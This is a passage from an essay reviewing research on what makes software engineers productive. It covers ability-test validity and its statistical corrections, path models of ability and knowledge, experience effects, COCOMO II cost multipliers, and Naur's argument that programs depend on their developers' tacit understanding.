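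Data from the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service used for many occupations, show the same effect. *GATB Validities*, another chapter by the National Academies committee, reports that the validity of the battery's cognitive score ranged from below −0.2 to above 0.7 across 755 studies. Among the 33 studies with more than 300 workers, 85% of the coefficients fell between 0.11 and 0.30. Chance may not explain all of this spread, since Schmitt (1984) found that much of the variation between published studies remained after correction for sample size. Still, the samples of 32 programmers, which gave a null result, and 13, which gave a correlation of 0.61, are too small to show that ability doesn't matter or that it matters enormously.

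### The people a company did not hire

Duvall's study also suffered from range restriction, which a larger sample would not have fixed. The company considered only applicants who scored 51 or more out of 95, so he could not see how those with lower scores would have performed. When everyone in a group has a fairly high score, the remaining differences in ability are small compared with everything else that affects their work, so the correlation between scores and performance falls.

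The standard correction needs only the observed correlation, r, and the ratio, u, of the standard deviation of scores among applicants to that among the people hired:

corrected correlation = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose the correlation among the people hired is 0.20 and their scores are half as spread out as those of all applicants, so u is 2. The numerator is 0.40, and the denominator is the square root of 1 − 0.04 + 0.16, or about 1.06. The corrected correlation is about 0.38, nearly double the observed one.

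The formula assumes that performance rises with test scores along a straight line, that performance varies equally around that line at every score, and that the company selected on the test itself. It also requires the standard deviation of applicants' scores, which researchers often don't know. Duvall doesn't report it, but his figures imply about 15 among applicants, compared with 10.5 among those hired, if applicants' scores followed a bell curve and only the cut-off removed people. The correction would then raise his correlation from 0.13 to 0.18.

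A second correction deals with errors in the ratings. If a supervisor's ratings partly reflect mood or favouritism, they will correlate less with ability. To correct for this, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is roughly how well two independent ratings of the same people agree. Duvall's summary ratings correlated 0.64 from one year to the next. If we take that as their reliability and apply both corrections, the correlation is about 0.23, still with enormous uncertainty.

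### How large a correction is justified

Most of the disagreement about the importance of ability comes from these two corrections. Few people dispute the raw correlations. In the older studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, scores correlated about 0.25 with supervisors' ratings. Here is what happens to a correlation of 0.25 under different assumptions:

| Spread of scores among workers, as a share of the spread among applicants | If the ratings have a reliability of 0.80 | If the ratings have a reliability of 0.60 |
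|---|---|---|
| 100% (no restriction) | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Hunter assumed a reliability of 0.60 and treated the entire American workforce as the applicants for every job. On average, this put the spread among workers in a job at about 80% of the spread among applicants. Correcting for both raises 0.25 to about 0.4, though the estimates in the government reports based on his work tended to be 0.5 or higher. The committee objected that highly educated people seldom apply for minimum-wage jobs, so the real applicants for any one job must differ less than the whole workforce. It accepted that some range restriction existed but didn't correct for it because it had no data on real applicants. It also preferred a reliability of 0.80. With these choices, its estimate for all 755 studies was about 0.30.

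The committee also noticed that Hunter's assumptions were inconsistent. In calculating the economic benefits of testing, he had assumed that hiring without tests was random. But random hiring would not restrict the range of ability, so there would be no restriction to correct for.

In the committee's review, correlations were lower in studies after 1972, around 0.2, even though workers' scores varied slightly more than in earlier studies. The committee ruled out changes in the mix of jobs and the performance measures as explanations, and called the drop a mystery.

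The higher estimates still prevailed for decades. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) put the validity of general ability at 0.51 and that of job-knowledge tests at 0.48. Schmidt later argued in *Select on Intelligence* that earlier methods had corrected too little for range restriction, and he raised his estimates for general ability to 0.66 for jobs of medium complexity and 0.74 for professional and managerial jobs.

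Sackett and his colleagues (2021) argued that the field had been correcting too much for range restriction. Researchers had taken the degree of restriction from the studies that reported it and applied it to all the others. But many of the others had tested existing employees whom the company had hired without using the test, so their scores might be nearly as varied as those of applicants. Without the excess correction, the estimate for general ability fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Structured interviews came first, at 0.42, and job-knowledge tests were at 0.40. In the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's article *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, Sackett calls the work a "course correction" and the most important paper of his career.

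He is right that one correction does not suit every study, but 0.31 may be somewhat low for software engineers. A company that never gives an ability test still looks at degrees, asks technical questions and dismisses people who can't do the work, all of which would remove some of the least able. The National Academies committee made a similar point about studies of existing employees, and it found no consistent difference between the correlations in those studies and in studies of applicants. Programming is also complex work, and most estimates of validity are higher for complex jobs. The early studies of IBM's test average about 0.4 to 0.45 after correction for unreliable ratings alone, but they are old, and small studies with favorable results may have inflated the average. A value between 0.3 and 0.5 for programmers seems reasonable. Raising the early average to 0.73 requires assuming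 both that the ratings are unreliable and that working programmers' scores vary only about half as much as applicants' scores.

A correlation corrected for range restriction describes how well general ability predicts performance among applicants. The differences in output that people notice at work are between engineers who have already been hired, and for them the relevant correlation is the one without that correction, which is probably between 0.2 and 0.4. An able applicant may therefore be a much better choice than a less able one, even though differences in ability may explain only a small part of why one engineer on a team outperforms another.

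### The route through knowledge

Ability may affect performance largely through knowledge, which is another case of mediation. So when job-knowledge tests outrank ability tests, it does not follow that knowledge matters more than ability.

Researchers study this with path models. They first decide which traits could cause which others and draw an arrow for each. They then estimate the strength of each arrow from the correlations, holding the other causes constant. To see how this works, take some invented numbers. Suppose ability correlates 0.50 with job knowledge and 0.40 with performance, and knowledge correlates 0.65 with performance. The direct effect of ability is what remains after allowing for knowledge:

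direct effect = (0.40 − 0.50 × 0.65) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.10

The same calculation for knowledge, holding ability constant, gives (0.65 − 0.50 × 0.40) / 0.75, or 0.60. The indirect effect of ability through knowledge is the product of the two path coefficients, 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. Adding the direct effect of 0.10 gives 0.40, the full correlation between ability and performance. In this example, three quarters of ability's effect comes through knowledge.

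In an equation that includes both knowledge and ability, the 0.10 for ability measures only what ability adds among people who already know the same amount. Comparing it with the 0.60 for knowledge therefore doesn't show that knowledge matters six times as much. A company that chose more able beginners over less able ones, and then let them learn, would see the ability effect of 0.40.

The best-known model of this kind comes from Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge (1986), in *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance*. They combined four studies with 1,474 workers in jobs of intermediate complexity, who had two to three years of experience on average. Job knowledge most strongly determined how well people performed sample tasks from the job. Ability had a substantial effect on knowledge and a smaller direct effect on performance. With experience held constant,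 ability's effect on knowledge grew considerably, presumably because workers with equal time in the job had had similar opportunities to learn.

Job knowledge affected supervisors' ratings several times as strongly as performance on the sample tasks did. Supervisors may find it easier to notice who knows the answers than who gets the work done. If so, studies that rely on ratings overstate how much knowledge matters for output.

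These workers were not programmers, but other studies found the same pattern. In *The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship*, 200 undergraduates dispatched trucks in a computer simulation. Knowledge of the task predicted their performance better than ability did, and ability affected performance through that knowledge. Ree, Carretta and Teachout (1995), in *A Path Model of U.S. Air Force Pilot Training and Its Antecedents*, studied 3,428 officers who had completed a 53-week flying course. Examiners who had never flown with a student graded each test flight. Ability affected how much the student pilots learned in the classroom, and affected their flying only through that learning.

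Ree and colleagues suggest that ability may have had no direct effect because all the students had so little flying experience. Others had expected small direct effects in the armed forces because military training is highly structured. Software work leaves more room for a direct effect. Schmidt explains that workers use ability directly when they face a problem that their existing knowledge doesn't cover. One example is the fault in the newly replaced database, which the bright newcomer might find before the veteran. An engineer who faces such problems every week should benefit more from ability than an equally knowledgeable engineer who faces one a year.

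### Evidence from people who program

*Programming Skill, Knowledge and Working Memory Among Professional Software Developers* (Bergersen and Gustafsson, 2011) is the most relevant study of professional developers. The researchers tested 65 developers from nine companies in eight European countries for two days. They inferred the developers' skill from programming tasks and measured programming knowledge and working memory with separate tests. Working memory is the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, as when following a value through several functions.

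Programming knowledge explained much of the difference in skill. Working memory and experience both affected skill through knowledge. This fits the investment hypothesis about fluid and crystallised ability, and suggests that developers with good working memory write better programs mainly because they have learned more about programming.

The study supports this route but does not measure it precisely, and the researchers described the study as a pilot with low statistical power. With 65 people, a direct effect of 0.2 would usually fail to reach significance, so the lack of a significant result does not rule one out. Because the developers took all the tests within the same two days, the data cannot show that memory came first and knowledge later. An interest in technical subjects, or a better education, could have improved both.

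A study of beginners deals with the question of order more convincingly. In Valerie Shute's *Who Is Likely to Acquire Programming Skills*, 260 people learned Pascal from a computer tutor and then took tests. Working memory, together with skill at identifying and sequencing the parts of algebra word problems and a few learning habits such as asking for hints, predicted 68% of the variance in the results. Since everyone received the same instruction, the differences can't be due to some people having had better courses. But the 68% is for all these predictors combined, so we can't tell how much working memory predicts alone. The study also looked at learning a first programming language, which is quite different from working on a large commercial system.

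Working memory is also an imperfect stand-in for general ability. The two overlap considerably, but someone who is good at remembering digits while doing sums may be worse at seeing which explanation fits the evidence. If reasoning affects programming in ways that working memory does not capture, Bergersen and Gustafsson could have missed a direct effect of general ability even with a much larger sample.

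The tests that employers use have the opposite weakness. Mashburn (2024) argues that the Wonderlic test and the US military's qualification test, often called measures of general ability, are better described as tests of verbal and numerical knowledge. Ree and colleagues estimated their student pilots' general ability partly from vocabulary and mathematical knowledge. Some of the predictive power that studies attribute to ability may therefore come from what people learned at school. This objection applies less to IBM's series and figure problems, though practice helps with those too.

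Measurement error can also make ability appear to affect performance directly when it does not. Suppose that ability affects performance only through knowledge, with path coefficients of 0.50 from ability to knowledge and 0.60 from knowledge to performance, and that the knowledge test has a reliability of 0.7. A researcher who does not correct for the test's unreliability will find a direct effect of about 0.11, because ability is correlated with the knowledge that the test missed. This is a serious concern in software, since no written test is likely to cover everything a developer has learned about how systems fail. A small direct effect in a path model could therefore reflect reasoning on the job or unmeasured knowledge.

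### Whether ability really causes the learning

All these models assume that ability causes knowledge, which correlations alone cannot prove. One reason to believe it is that ability scores tend to predict learning better than they predict later performance. For jobs that involved analysing, compiling or computing, the 755 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery found that the cognitive score correlated 0.35 with success in training and 0.23 with performance at work. The committee cautions that trainers usually measure success with written tests, which might inflate the training correlation because they resemble ability tests.

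Changes in how employers hire provide another kind of evidence. *Intelligence matters more than you think for career success* describes a US Steel plant that gave apprenticeships to the people with the highest scores on an ability test until 1978, when it switched to a test that most people passed and chose among them by seniority. Trainees then learned less and dropped out more often, and those who finished took longer. The path models would predict the drop in learning, but ability was not the only thing that changed, because choosing by seniority presumably also brought in older trainees.

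In *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019) reviewed the evidence and concluded that general ability still predicts job performance after extensive experience. They find the research on experts in particular fields harder to interpret because it suffers from small samples and range restriction. In software, people keep having to learn new tools and unfamiliar systems, which is another reason to expect the advantage of higher ability to last.

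Ability can therefore be a real cause of output even if engineers spend most of the working day using what they already know. But much of what engineers know does not depend on their ability. If ability correlates 0.5 with job knowledge, as in the worked example, it accounts for a quarter of the variance in that knowledge. The other three quarters must come from other sources, such as how long engineers have done the work, which problems they happened to meet, who taught them and how much they wanted to learn.

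## What experience adds, and what experts know

If engineers spend most of the day using what they have already learned, those who have worked longest should get the most done. Jørgensen tested this on two of his data sets, the 20 Norwegian consultants and the programmers from the training course. He sorted each set by years of experience and divided it into quarters. In the table, 1.00 is the productivity of the median developer in the same set. Most of the averages are above 1 because a few very fast developers raise them.

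| Quarter | Consultants: years of experience | Consultants: average productivity | Course: years of experience | Course: average productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 2 to 4.8 | 1.39 | 0 to 1 | 1.14 |
| Second | 4.8 to 6 | 1.31 | 1 to 4 | 1.26 |
| Third | 6 to 8.3 | 0.95 | 4 to 10 | 1.08 |
| Most experienced | 8.3 to 18 | 1.18 | 10 to 39 | 0.81 |

The correlation between experience and productivity was −0.22 among the consultants and −0.27 among the 453 course participants with known experience. With only 20 consultants, the first figure could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.60 to 0.25. The second is too large to be due to chance in a group of that size. More experienced course participants tended to be slower, but experience accounts for only about 7% of the variance in their productivity.

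In *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020), Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues studied 1,356 developers from the same course to test an old belief that it takes 5,000 hours to turn a novice into an expert. They concluded that, overall, experience neither raised the developers' rate of production nor reduced their defects. This is not independent confirmation, because the data come from the same course.

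*Empirical Evaluation of the Effects of Experience on Code Quality* (Dieste, Aranda and colleagues, 2017) reports ten small experiments with more than 100 people. The participants were professionals at four companies in Finland and Estonia and students at three universities in Spain and Ecuador. Each had two hours to write a program that either steered a rover around obstacles on a grid or kept score in a game of bowling. Most did not finish, so the researchers measured productivity by the share of automatic checks that each program passed.

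Years of programming in industry made no difference to productivity or code quality, but years of programming at university helped, as did familiarity with the testing tools and the editor. Dieste and colleagues suggest that university courses involve deliberate practice, meaning effortful exercises that people do to improve, while routine work does not. Their data can't establish this, because people who programmed more at university may also have been keener or more able. The benefit of knowing the tools is simpler to explain, since knowledge helps when the task requires it.

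Other occupations show a similar pattern. *Job Experience Correlates of Job Performance* (McDaniel, Schmidt and Hunter, 1988) found that experience predicts performance best among people early in their careers and in simpler jobs. Experience may be a better predictor in simpler jobs because people learn them mostly by doing them, whereas many people who enter complex jobs, including most software engineers, have already studied for years.

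### Why years predict so little

One explanation is that beginners improve fast but learning then levels off. In a 1983 experiment that Dieste and colleagues summarise, students wrote short Pascal programs. Accuracy was 19% among those partway through a first course, 49% among those in a second course and 83% among advanced undergraduates. Nobody can keep improving at that rate, and *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015), a review, concludes that after several years, individual differences probably matter more than further experience.

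Suppose that each doubling of experience lets a programmer finish a task in 10% less time. Going from one year of experience to eight is three doublings, which saves her 27%. The next eight years save only another 10%. A 10% difference would be hard to notice among colleagues whose lasting speeds differ by a factor of three. But this levelling off would still produce a weak positive correlation, and Jørgensen's correlations are negative.

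Sonnentag and colleagues point out that specific knowledge goes out of date very quickly in software. Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise*, surveyed 335 developers, including 86 older ones with an average age of 60. The older group had a median of 35 years of programming experience but only a year and a half with Java. One developer, aged 57, felt that new technologies kept passing him by. Each time he took one up, he had a huge amount to learn and struggled to work as fast as younger colleagues who already knew it.

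This probably explains little of the result from the training course, however, because the instructors told participants to use the language they were most comfortable with and the exercises required no new technology. Ageing is a likelier cause of that result. As fluid ability declines and knowledge grows, the two changes could roughly cancel out in an engineer's output, so years of experience would predict almost nothing about it. A 66-year-old software architect described something like this to Baltes and Diehl. He could no longer hold as much in short-term memory and made up for it by writing simpler functions. His results were still good, but he was much slower.

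Baltes and Diehl also asked 205 developers whether they had ever seen their own or a colleague's programming performance decline significantly, and 41.5% had. Only 13 answers gave age as a reason, while 34 mentioned loss of motivation, often because the work had become routine, and 32 mentioned changes in the working environment. These are recollections, and people may prefer to attribute a decline to dull work rather than ageing. But they suggest that some of the decline is unrelated to ability or knowledge.

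Another possibility is that the best programmers stop programming. Imagine five developers who complete 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 tasks a month, an average of 10. Over ten years, each becomes 20% faster, but the two best move into management. The three who remain complete 7.2, 9.6 and 12 tasks, an average of 9.6. A researcher who compared them with a new group like the original five would conclude that experience had made people slower, even though everyone had improved. Hiring can have a similar effect. If a client accepts people with two years of experience only when they are unusually good, but accepts less impressive people who have fifteen, experience and talent will be negatively correlated among those hired.

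These effects are plausible, but we don't know how large they are, because none of these studies followed the same developers over their careers. They also complicate another of Jørgensen's findings, that productivity didn't vary more among experienced developers. It should vary more if able people learn faster, because they would pull further ahead each year. On the course, the 90th-to-10th percentile ratio was 3.14 in the least experienced quarter and 2.59 in the most experienced. This may mean that ability makes little difference to what people learn after their first years in the job. But if some of the fastest learners had already moved into management, the gap would look narrower than it was.

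The last explanation is that the experiments gave veterans little chance to use what they knew. Dieste and colleagues chose exercises outside the participants' fields of work so that familiarity with the subject would not affect the results. An engineer who had spent ten years learning how large payment systems fail could use little of that knowledge in a bowling exercise. Participants in the training course received the formulas and algorithms, were told not to use library procedures, and wrote programs that usually took 100 to 200 lines. According to Sonnentag and colleagues, few studies of experts have used tasks lasting two hours or more.

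This must explain part of the puzzle, but probably not all of it. Jørgensen lists Bryan's 12 years of workplace records, which cover programmers doing their ordinary jobs, among the studies that found little or no correlation between experience and productivity. He also lists Bergersen and Gustafsson's study, in which a test of programming knowledge explained much of the difference in skill. This is good evidence that years of experience are a poor measure of knowledge. Two people with ten years each may have learned very different amounts, and Sonnentag and colleagues cite some evidence that variety of experience matters more than its length.

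### What experts know

Researchers have tried to find out what this knowledge consists of by comparing experts with other people. But they have chosen the experts in two ways. Of the comparative studies published between 1981 and 1997, 84% defined expertise by months or years of experience, typically by comparing students with professionals. A smaller number compared professionals who performed well with professionals who performed moderately. Sonnentag and colleagues set the two kinds of results side by side:

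| | Experienced people, compared with inexperienced | High performers, compared with moderate performers |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | Spend more time on it | Spend less time on it, and form an adequate picture early |
| Reading and writing programs | Think in abstract concepts and goals | Pursue abstract goals, and relate the code to its purpose |
| Testing and debugging | Form hypotheses and look for inconsistencies | Search actively for problems |
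| Knowledge | Organise it in larger, more meaningful groups | Have broader and more detailed knowledge |
| Working with others | Not studied | Spend more time communicating and cooperating |

The two comparisons contradict each other in the first row. Students rush into a design, while professionals have learned to find out first what the client wants. But the better professionals seem to understand the requirements sooner, while moderate performers are still analysing them late in the project. A manager who knew only the first comparison might think the engineer who spends longest on the requirements is the best.

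The best-established difference in knowledge between experts and novices is in chunks, familiar patterns that a person remembers and handles as single items. In a 1981 experiment by McKeithen and colleagues, summarised by Dieste and colleagues, programmers looked at a 31-line program for two minutes and then wrote down what they remembered. Experts recalled about three times as many lines as novices. When the researchers scrambled the order of the lines, most of the difference disappeared, so the experts' advantage came mainly from recognising meaningful groups of lines rather than from better memory in general. Sonnentag and colleagues note that in some other studies experienced people also recalled more of a scrambled program, so chunks may not be the whole explanation.

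A programming plan is a stock way of achieving a common goal. To calculate an average, for example, a program keeps a running total and a count, checks that the count is not zero, and divides the total by the count. In 1984 Elliot Soloway and Kate Ehrlich tested whether programmers use such plans when they read code. They removed one line from each of several short programs and asked 94 beginners and 45 advanced students to fill it in, counting an answer as correct if it completed the intended plan. The advanced students did better on conventional programs, but lost most of their advantage on programs that carried out the same plans in unconventional ways.

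Chunks and plans help explain how knowledge can make up for lower general ability. A veteran debugging forty lines of code sees them as a retry loop with a limit on the number of attempts. He has less to keep in mind than a newcomer who sees only separate lines, so he can follow a longer chain of causes with the same working memory. A very able newcomer may manage by holding all forty lines in her head, but this leaves her less capacity for finding the fault. She will lose this disadvantage as she learns the patterns.

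High performers may know more strategies, but they also use their knowledge differently. When Sonnentag asked 40 professionals what they would recommend to an inexperienced colleague working on the same design, the high performers named twice as many strategies. Davies, however, found that experienced programmers did not necessarily know more plans than novices. The experienced programmers concentrated on the most important parts of a plan and switched easily between plans, while novices tended to work through one from beginning to end. Pennington found that the professionals who understood a program best kept moving between the code and its purpose. They would study a few lines, work out what these meant for a customer or a payment, and then return to the code to check. Poor performers thought about only one or the other.

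High performers also spend their time differently. In a study of 200 professionals, Sonnentag had colleagues nominate the experts. The nominees spent more time than others in review meetings and consultations, but no more on design, coding or testing. Nominations may favour people who talk to their colleagues a lot, but other methods gave similar results. Curtis and colleagues studied 17 projects and found that exceptional designers did much of their design work while interacting with the team. At Bell Laboratories, Kelley and Caplan found that top performers had better networks of colleagues, and that cognitive ability did not account for their advantage. Range restriction may explain the last result, since a famous research laboratory could hire very selectively.

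Ferris, Witt and Hochwarter (2001) found that social skill was more strongly related to job performance among programmers with high general mental ability than among other programmers. This suggests that ability improves performance more when an engineer can also get information from colleagues and persuade them. But Sonnentag and colleagues warn that most of this research is correlational. Experts may perform well because they talk to people, or they may have time to talk because they find the technical work easy.

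### Routine and adaptive expertise

Familiar patterns help programmers less when the work changes, and may even hinder them. Two experiments on learning a new approach to programming gave conflicting results.

Agarwal and colleagues gave a design problem to 22 computer scientists and 24 business students. The computer scientists had more than two years of experience with process-oriented design, which organises a program around a sequence of steps, and the business students knew little about it. The problem required object-oriented design, which organises a program around things such as customers and invoices, each with its own data and operations. The computer scientists did no better than the business students on the structure and behaviour of the program, and did worse on some details of the processing.

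Collani and Schömann studied people learning the programming language LISP and defined expertise by how well people programmed, not how long they had been programming. The better programmers transferred their skills to the new language faster and with fewer errors.

Sonnentag and colleagues explain the seemingly conflicting results by distinguishing routine expertise, for familiar tasks, from adaptive expertise, for new ones. Years of process-oriented design may have given the computer scientists only the routine kind. The high performers in the other experiment may have had a deeper understanding of programming that does not depend on one language.

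This explanation is reasonable, but nobody measured either kind of expertise in these experiments. The better programmers may also have had more general ability, in which case they would have learned LISP faster even if nothing they already knew carried over. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare programmers who scored equally on an ability test but differed in how deeply they understood programming. The first experiment also had only 46 people, so the researchers would usually have missed a moderate advantage for the computer scientists.

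The distinction matters in practice because engineers often have to adapt. In the second round of their survey, Baltes and Diehl asked 213 developers what skills an expert needs. Developers mentioned problem solving most often (84), followed by the drive to keep learning (55) and communication (42). When asked which tasks an expert should be good at, they mentioned designing the overall structure of software (95) slightly more often than writing code (91). They also mentioned understanding requirements (52), testing (48) and communicating (44). Timed programming exercises cover only some of these tasks.

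The answers are opinions about experts and don't measure what makes engineers productive. They also don't separate ability from knowledge. "Problem solving" included breaking a large problem into small ones, which might come from strong reasoning or from practice with similar problems. Developers may give length of experience too much credit. In the two younger samples, those with more years of programming tended to rate their own expertise higher, though years hardly predict performance in the experiments.

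### A cost model that rates capability and experience separately

Timed exercises can't show how much experience matters over a whole project. Evidence on that comes from COCOMO II, which Barry Boehm's group at the University of Southern California developed from his earlier cost-estimation model. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) explains how the researchers fitted it to records of 161 projects. The basic formula is:

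effort = 2.94 × size^E × (the product of the effort multipliers)

Effort is in person-months, and size is in thousands of lines of code. The exponent E is above 1 for most large projects because effort grows faster than size. An average project of 100,000 lines, with an E of 1.15, needs about 587 person-months. The multipliers adjust this figure for the product, the computers, the people and the working conditions. An average rating gives a multiplier of 1.00, which leaves the figure unchanged.

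Six of the multipliers describe the people. In this model, analysts are the people who work on requirements and design. The platform is the hardware and supporting software the product runs on.

| What managers rate | Lowest rating | Multiplier | Highest rating | Multiplier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst capability | 15th percentile | 1.42 | 90th percentile | 0.71 | 2.00 |
| Programmer capability | 15th percentile | 1.34 | 90th percentile | 0.76 | 1.76 |
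| Experience with this type of application | 2 months or less | 1.22 | 6 years | 0.81 | 1.51 |
| Experience with the platform | 2 months or less | 1.19 | 6 years | 0.85 | 1.40 |
| Experience with the language and tools | 2 months or less | 1.20 | 6 years | 0.84 | 1.43 |
| Staff continuity | 48% leave each year | 1.29 | 3% leave each year | 0.81 | 1.59 |

Raising both capability ratings from lowest to highest cuts estimated effort by a factor of about 3.5 (2.00 × 1.76). Raising all three experience ratings from lowest to highest cuts it by a factor of about 3.0 (1.51 × 1.40 × 1.43). In the 587-person-month project, with everything else average, the capability change reduces the estimate from about 1,116 person-months to 317, and the experience change reduces it from about 1,022 to 339.

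The gap between capability and experience was wider in the original 1981 version of the model. The multipliers in the *COCOMO Quick Reference* imply a 4.2-fold range for capability in that version and a 2.5-fold range for experience. This change is a reason not to read much into the difference between 3.5 and 3.0. Every multiplier in the newer version is also uncertain, because the researchers had fewer than eight projects for each factor they needed to estimate.

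The comparison also depends on whether staff continuity counts as knowledge or capability, which cannot be determined from the 161 projects. If it counts as knowledge, because people who leave take what they know with them, the range for knowledge rises from 3.0 to about 4.8 and exceeds the range for capability. But Boehm's group combines continuity with capability in a simplified version of the model for early planning, which makes the capability range 5.6, against 3.0 for experience.

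The scales also cover different ranges. The capability ratings run from the 15th to the 90th percentile of teams, so about a quarter of teams fall outside them. The experience ratings start with a team that has spent two months or less with this kind of application, this platform and this language, which must be rare outside a new venture. Effort changes 1.7-fold between two months and one year of experience, and only another 1.7-fold between one year and six years.

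The first ten months of experience save about as much, proportionally, as the next five years, and the scale stops at six years, which is the levelling off described earlier. The ratings also count only experience relevant to the project, so an engineer who moves from banking to aircraft control after 20 years starts again at the bottom of the application scale. For both reasons, the model is compatible with Jørgensen's finding that total years predict little. Half of his consultants already had at least six years when they joined the study.

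The capability multipliers are harder to interpret, because they rely on managers' subjective ratings of whole teams. The 3.5-fold range is larger than the roughly 3-fold lasting difference between individuals at the 10th and 90th percentiles. It should be smaller, because strong and weak members partly balance out within a team. Perhaps strong engineers tend to work together, or good teams achieve more than their members would separately. The ratings may also be circular, since a manager who knows that a project finished early is likely to remember its team as capable.

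Capability in COCOMO II is also much broader than general ability. Under the manual, managers rate a team's ability, efficiency, thoroughness, communication, and cooperation. They are supposed to leave out experience, but they can leave out only the time spent, because they have no separate measure of what people learned in that time. If two teams each have three years with a platform and one understands it far better, the difference counts as capability. Some of the 3.5-fold range attributed to capability must therefore be accumulated knowledge, and the experience ratings understate how much knowledge matters.

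Staff continuity is less affected by this problem because managers can count departures. With the other ratings unchanged, a project that loses 48% of its staff each year needs 59% more effort than one that loses 3%. Keeping those ratings unchanged means that the replacements are as capable as the people who left and have as many years of experience with the same type of application, platform and language. Recruitment and disruption presumably account for some of the extra effort, and much of the rest probably goes into relearning what the people who left knew about the system.

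## Knowledge of a particular codebase and team

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that engineers can never take over a project just by reading the code and documentation their predecessors left. In his view, the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build up as they work, and the program text is secondary. His argument implies that the extra effort COCOMO II associates with high staff turnover is not just reading time.

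### Naur's argument

Naur calls this understanding a theory, a term he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. An engineer who has the theory of a billing system can say which real transactions each part of the code handles, why that part takes the form it does, and how to change it when the company starts charging in a new way. The argument runs as follows:

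1. A program has to keep changing, because the activity it serves keeps changing.
2. To change it well, someone must see how the new demand resembles what the program already does. If the company starts selling annual subscriptions, an engineer has to recognise whether a renewal is more like a new sale or more like a retried payment.
3. Nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than they can for faces, tunes or the taste of wine.
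4. Documents therefore cannot convey the whole theory. New programmers have to work closely with people who already have it, much as music students learn an instrument under a teacher.
5. If the whole team leaves, the theory goes with it. The program may still run, but Naur calls it dead, because nobody can now change it intelligently. Later programmers add patches that work but do not fit the design, and the program decays.

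Naur supports this with two cases. In the first, one group had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. A second group wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language and a different computer. The second group received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from the first group. Even so, several of its main proposals ignored facilities already built into the compiler and relied on patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure. The first group spotted these problems at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

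The second case concerns a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time for several years, beginning during its design. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly got stuck on problems that the fault finders solved easily.

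### Can strangers take over a program?

These cases are weaker evidence than they first seem. The documentation discussed at length the facilities that the second compiler group overlooked, so someone had put that knowledge into words. The group lacked a sense of when it applied. Naur would answer that this sense is what he means by a theory. But the group was also new to the compiler, and another year with it might have been enough. The fault finders had both contact with the system's designers and years of practice, and we cannot tell from the case which mattered.

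There is also a gap between the third step and the fourth. People can learn to recognise a face without rules or a teacher who already knows it, just by seeing it often enough. Computers now recognise faces too, although nobody wrote down the criteria. An engineer might similarly build a theory of a program by reading it, running it and seeing what breaks.

Naur partly concedes this. He calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a program's theory from documentation alone, but describes the attempt as costly and likely to produce a different theory from the original. He would rather the new team threw away the old code and solved the problem afresh, which he expects to cost no more. If they can do that, they can build a good theory without the old team, and the company's loss is time and money.

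Programmers sometimes succeed in taking over a program they did not write. In 1995 a group of webmasters took over a web server program whose development had stalled after its main author left the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Their version, Apache, became the most widely used web server within about a year. Naur could reply that the webmasters had been fixing and extending the program for their own sites, so they had part of its theory. They also soon replaced the inherited core with a new design, much as he recommends.

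Barn and Clark raise a different objection, that one program may have several theories and that people must be able to state these independently of the program. An accountant and an engineer could give different but correct accounts of the same billing system. This casts doubt on the idea that there is a single theory for a newcomer to inherit. But it only slightly weakens the practical part of Naur's argument, which requires only that some important knowledge is missing from the documents. That knowledge is better described as hard to recover than as impossible to express, and how hard depends on the kind of knowledge.

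### What a team could write down

Some local knowledge is easy to record. A build command, which turns the source code into a running program, fits on one line. A newcomer who can't find it loses an hour, or only a minute if they ask a colleague.

Engineers can easily record the reason for an odd design choice when they make it, but recovering the reason later is hard because the code doesn't show the alternatives they rejected or the fault they were trying to avoid. Teams could write down every reason, but most of these notes would never help anyone, and nobody knows in advance which ones will.

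A customer may depend on a bug, such as odd rounding. An engineer who knows this can warn everyone else with a one-sentence comment in the code, but the dependence is hard to discover. The customer may not realise that the rounding is a bug, and the company may find out only when a fix breaks something. Engineers cannot find the dependence by reasoning about the code, because it lies in the customer's spreadsheets.

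Even simple tasks can require knowledge of a particular codebase and team. *How AI Raises the Bar for Developers*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of sorting a list, which any programming student can do. In a real system, the programmer also has to know which records to sort, by what key, where the data come from and what format the next program requires. This information is often scattered across several documents or known only to the system's architects.

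Tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words, is the hardest kind to record. In *Mining Micro-practices from Operational Data*, Zhou and Mockus (2014) count as tacit knowledge the small routines developers use to test code, sort bug reports or help newcomers. Documents usually omit these routines or describe them wrongly, and people learn them by doing the work.

Their example is the sorting of bug reports at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Contributors who were not developers filtered out invalid reports well, and filled in most missing details as accurately as developers did. They had more trouble deciding which of Mozilla's more than 85 interdependent products a report concerned, and chose the wrong one 29% of the time. Developers, who knew the system, had a real advantage at this but still chose the wrong product 18% of the time.

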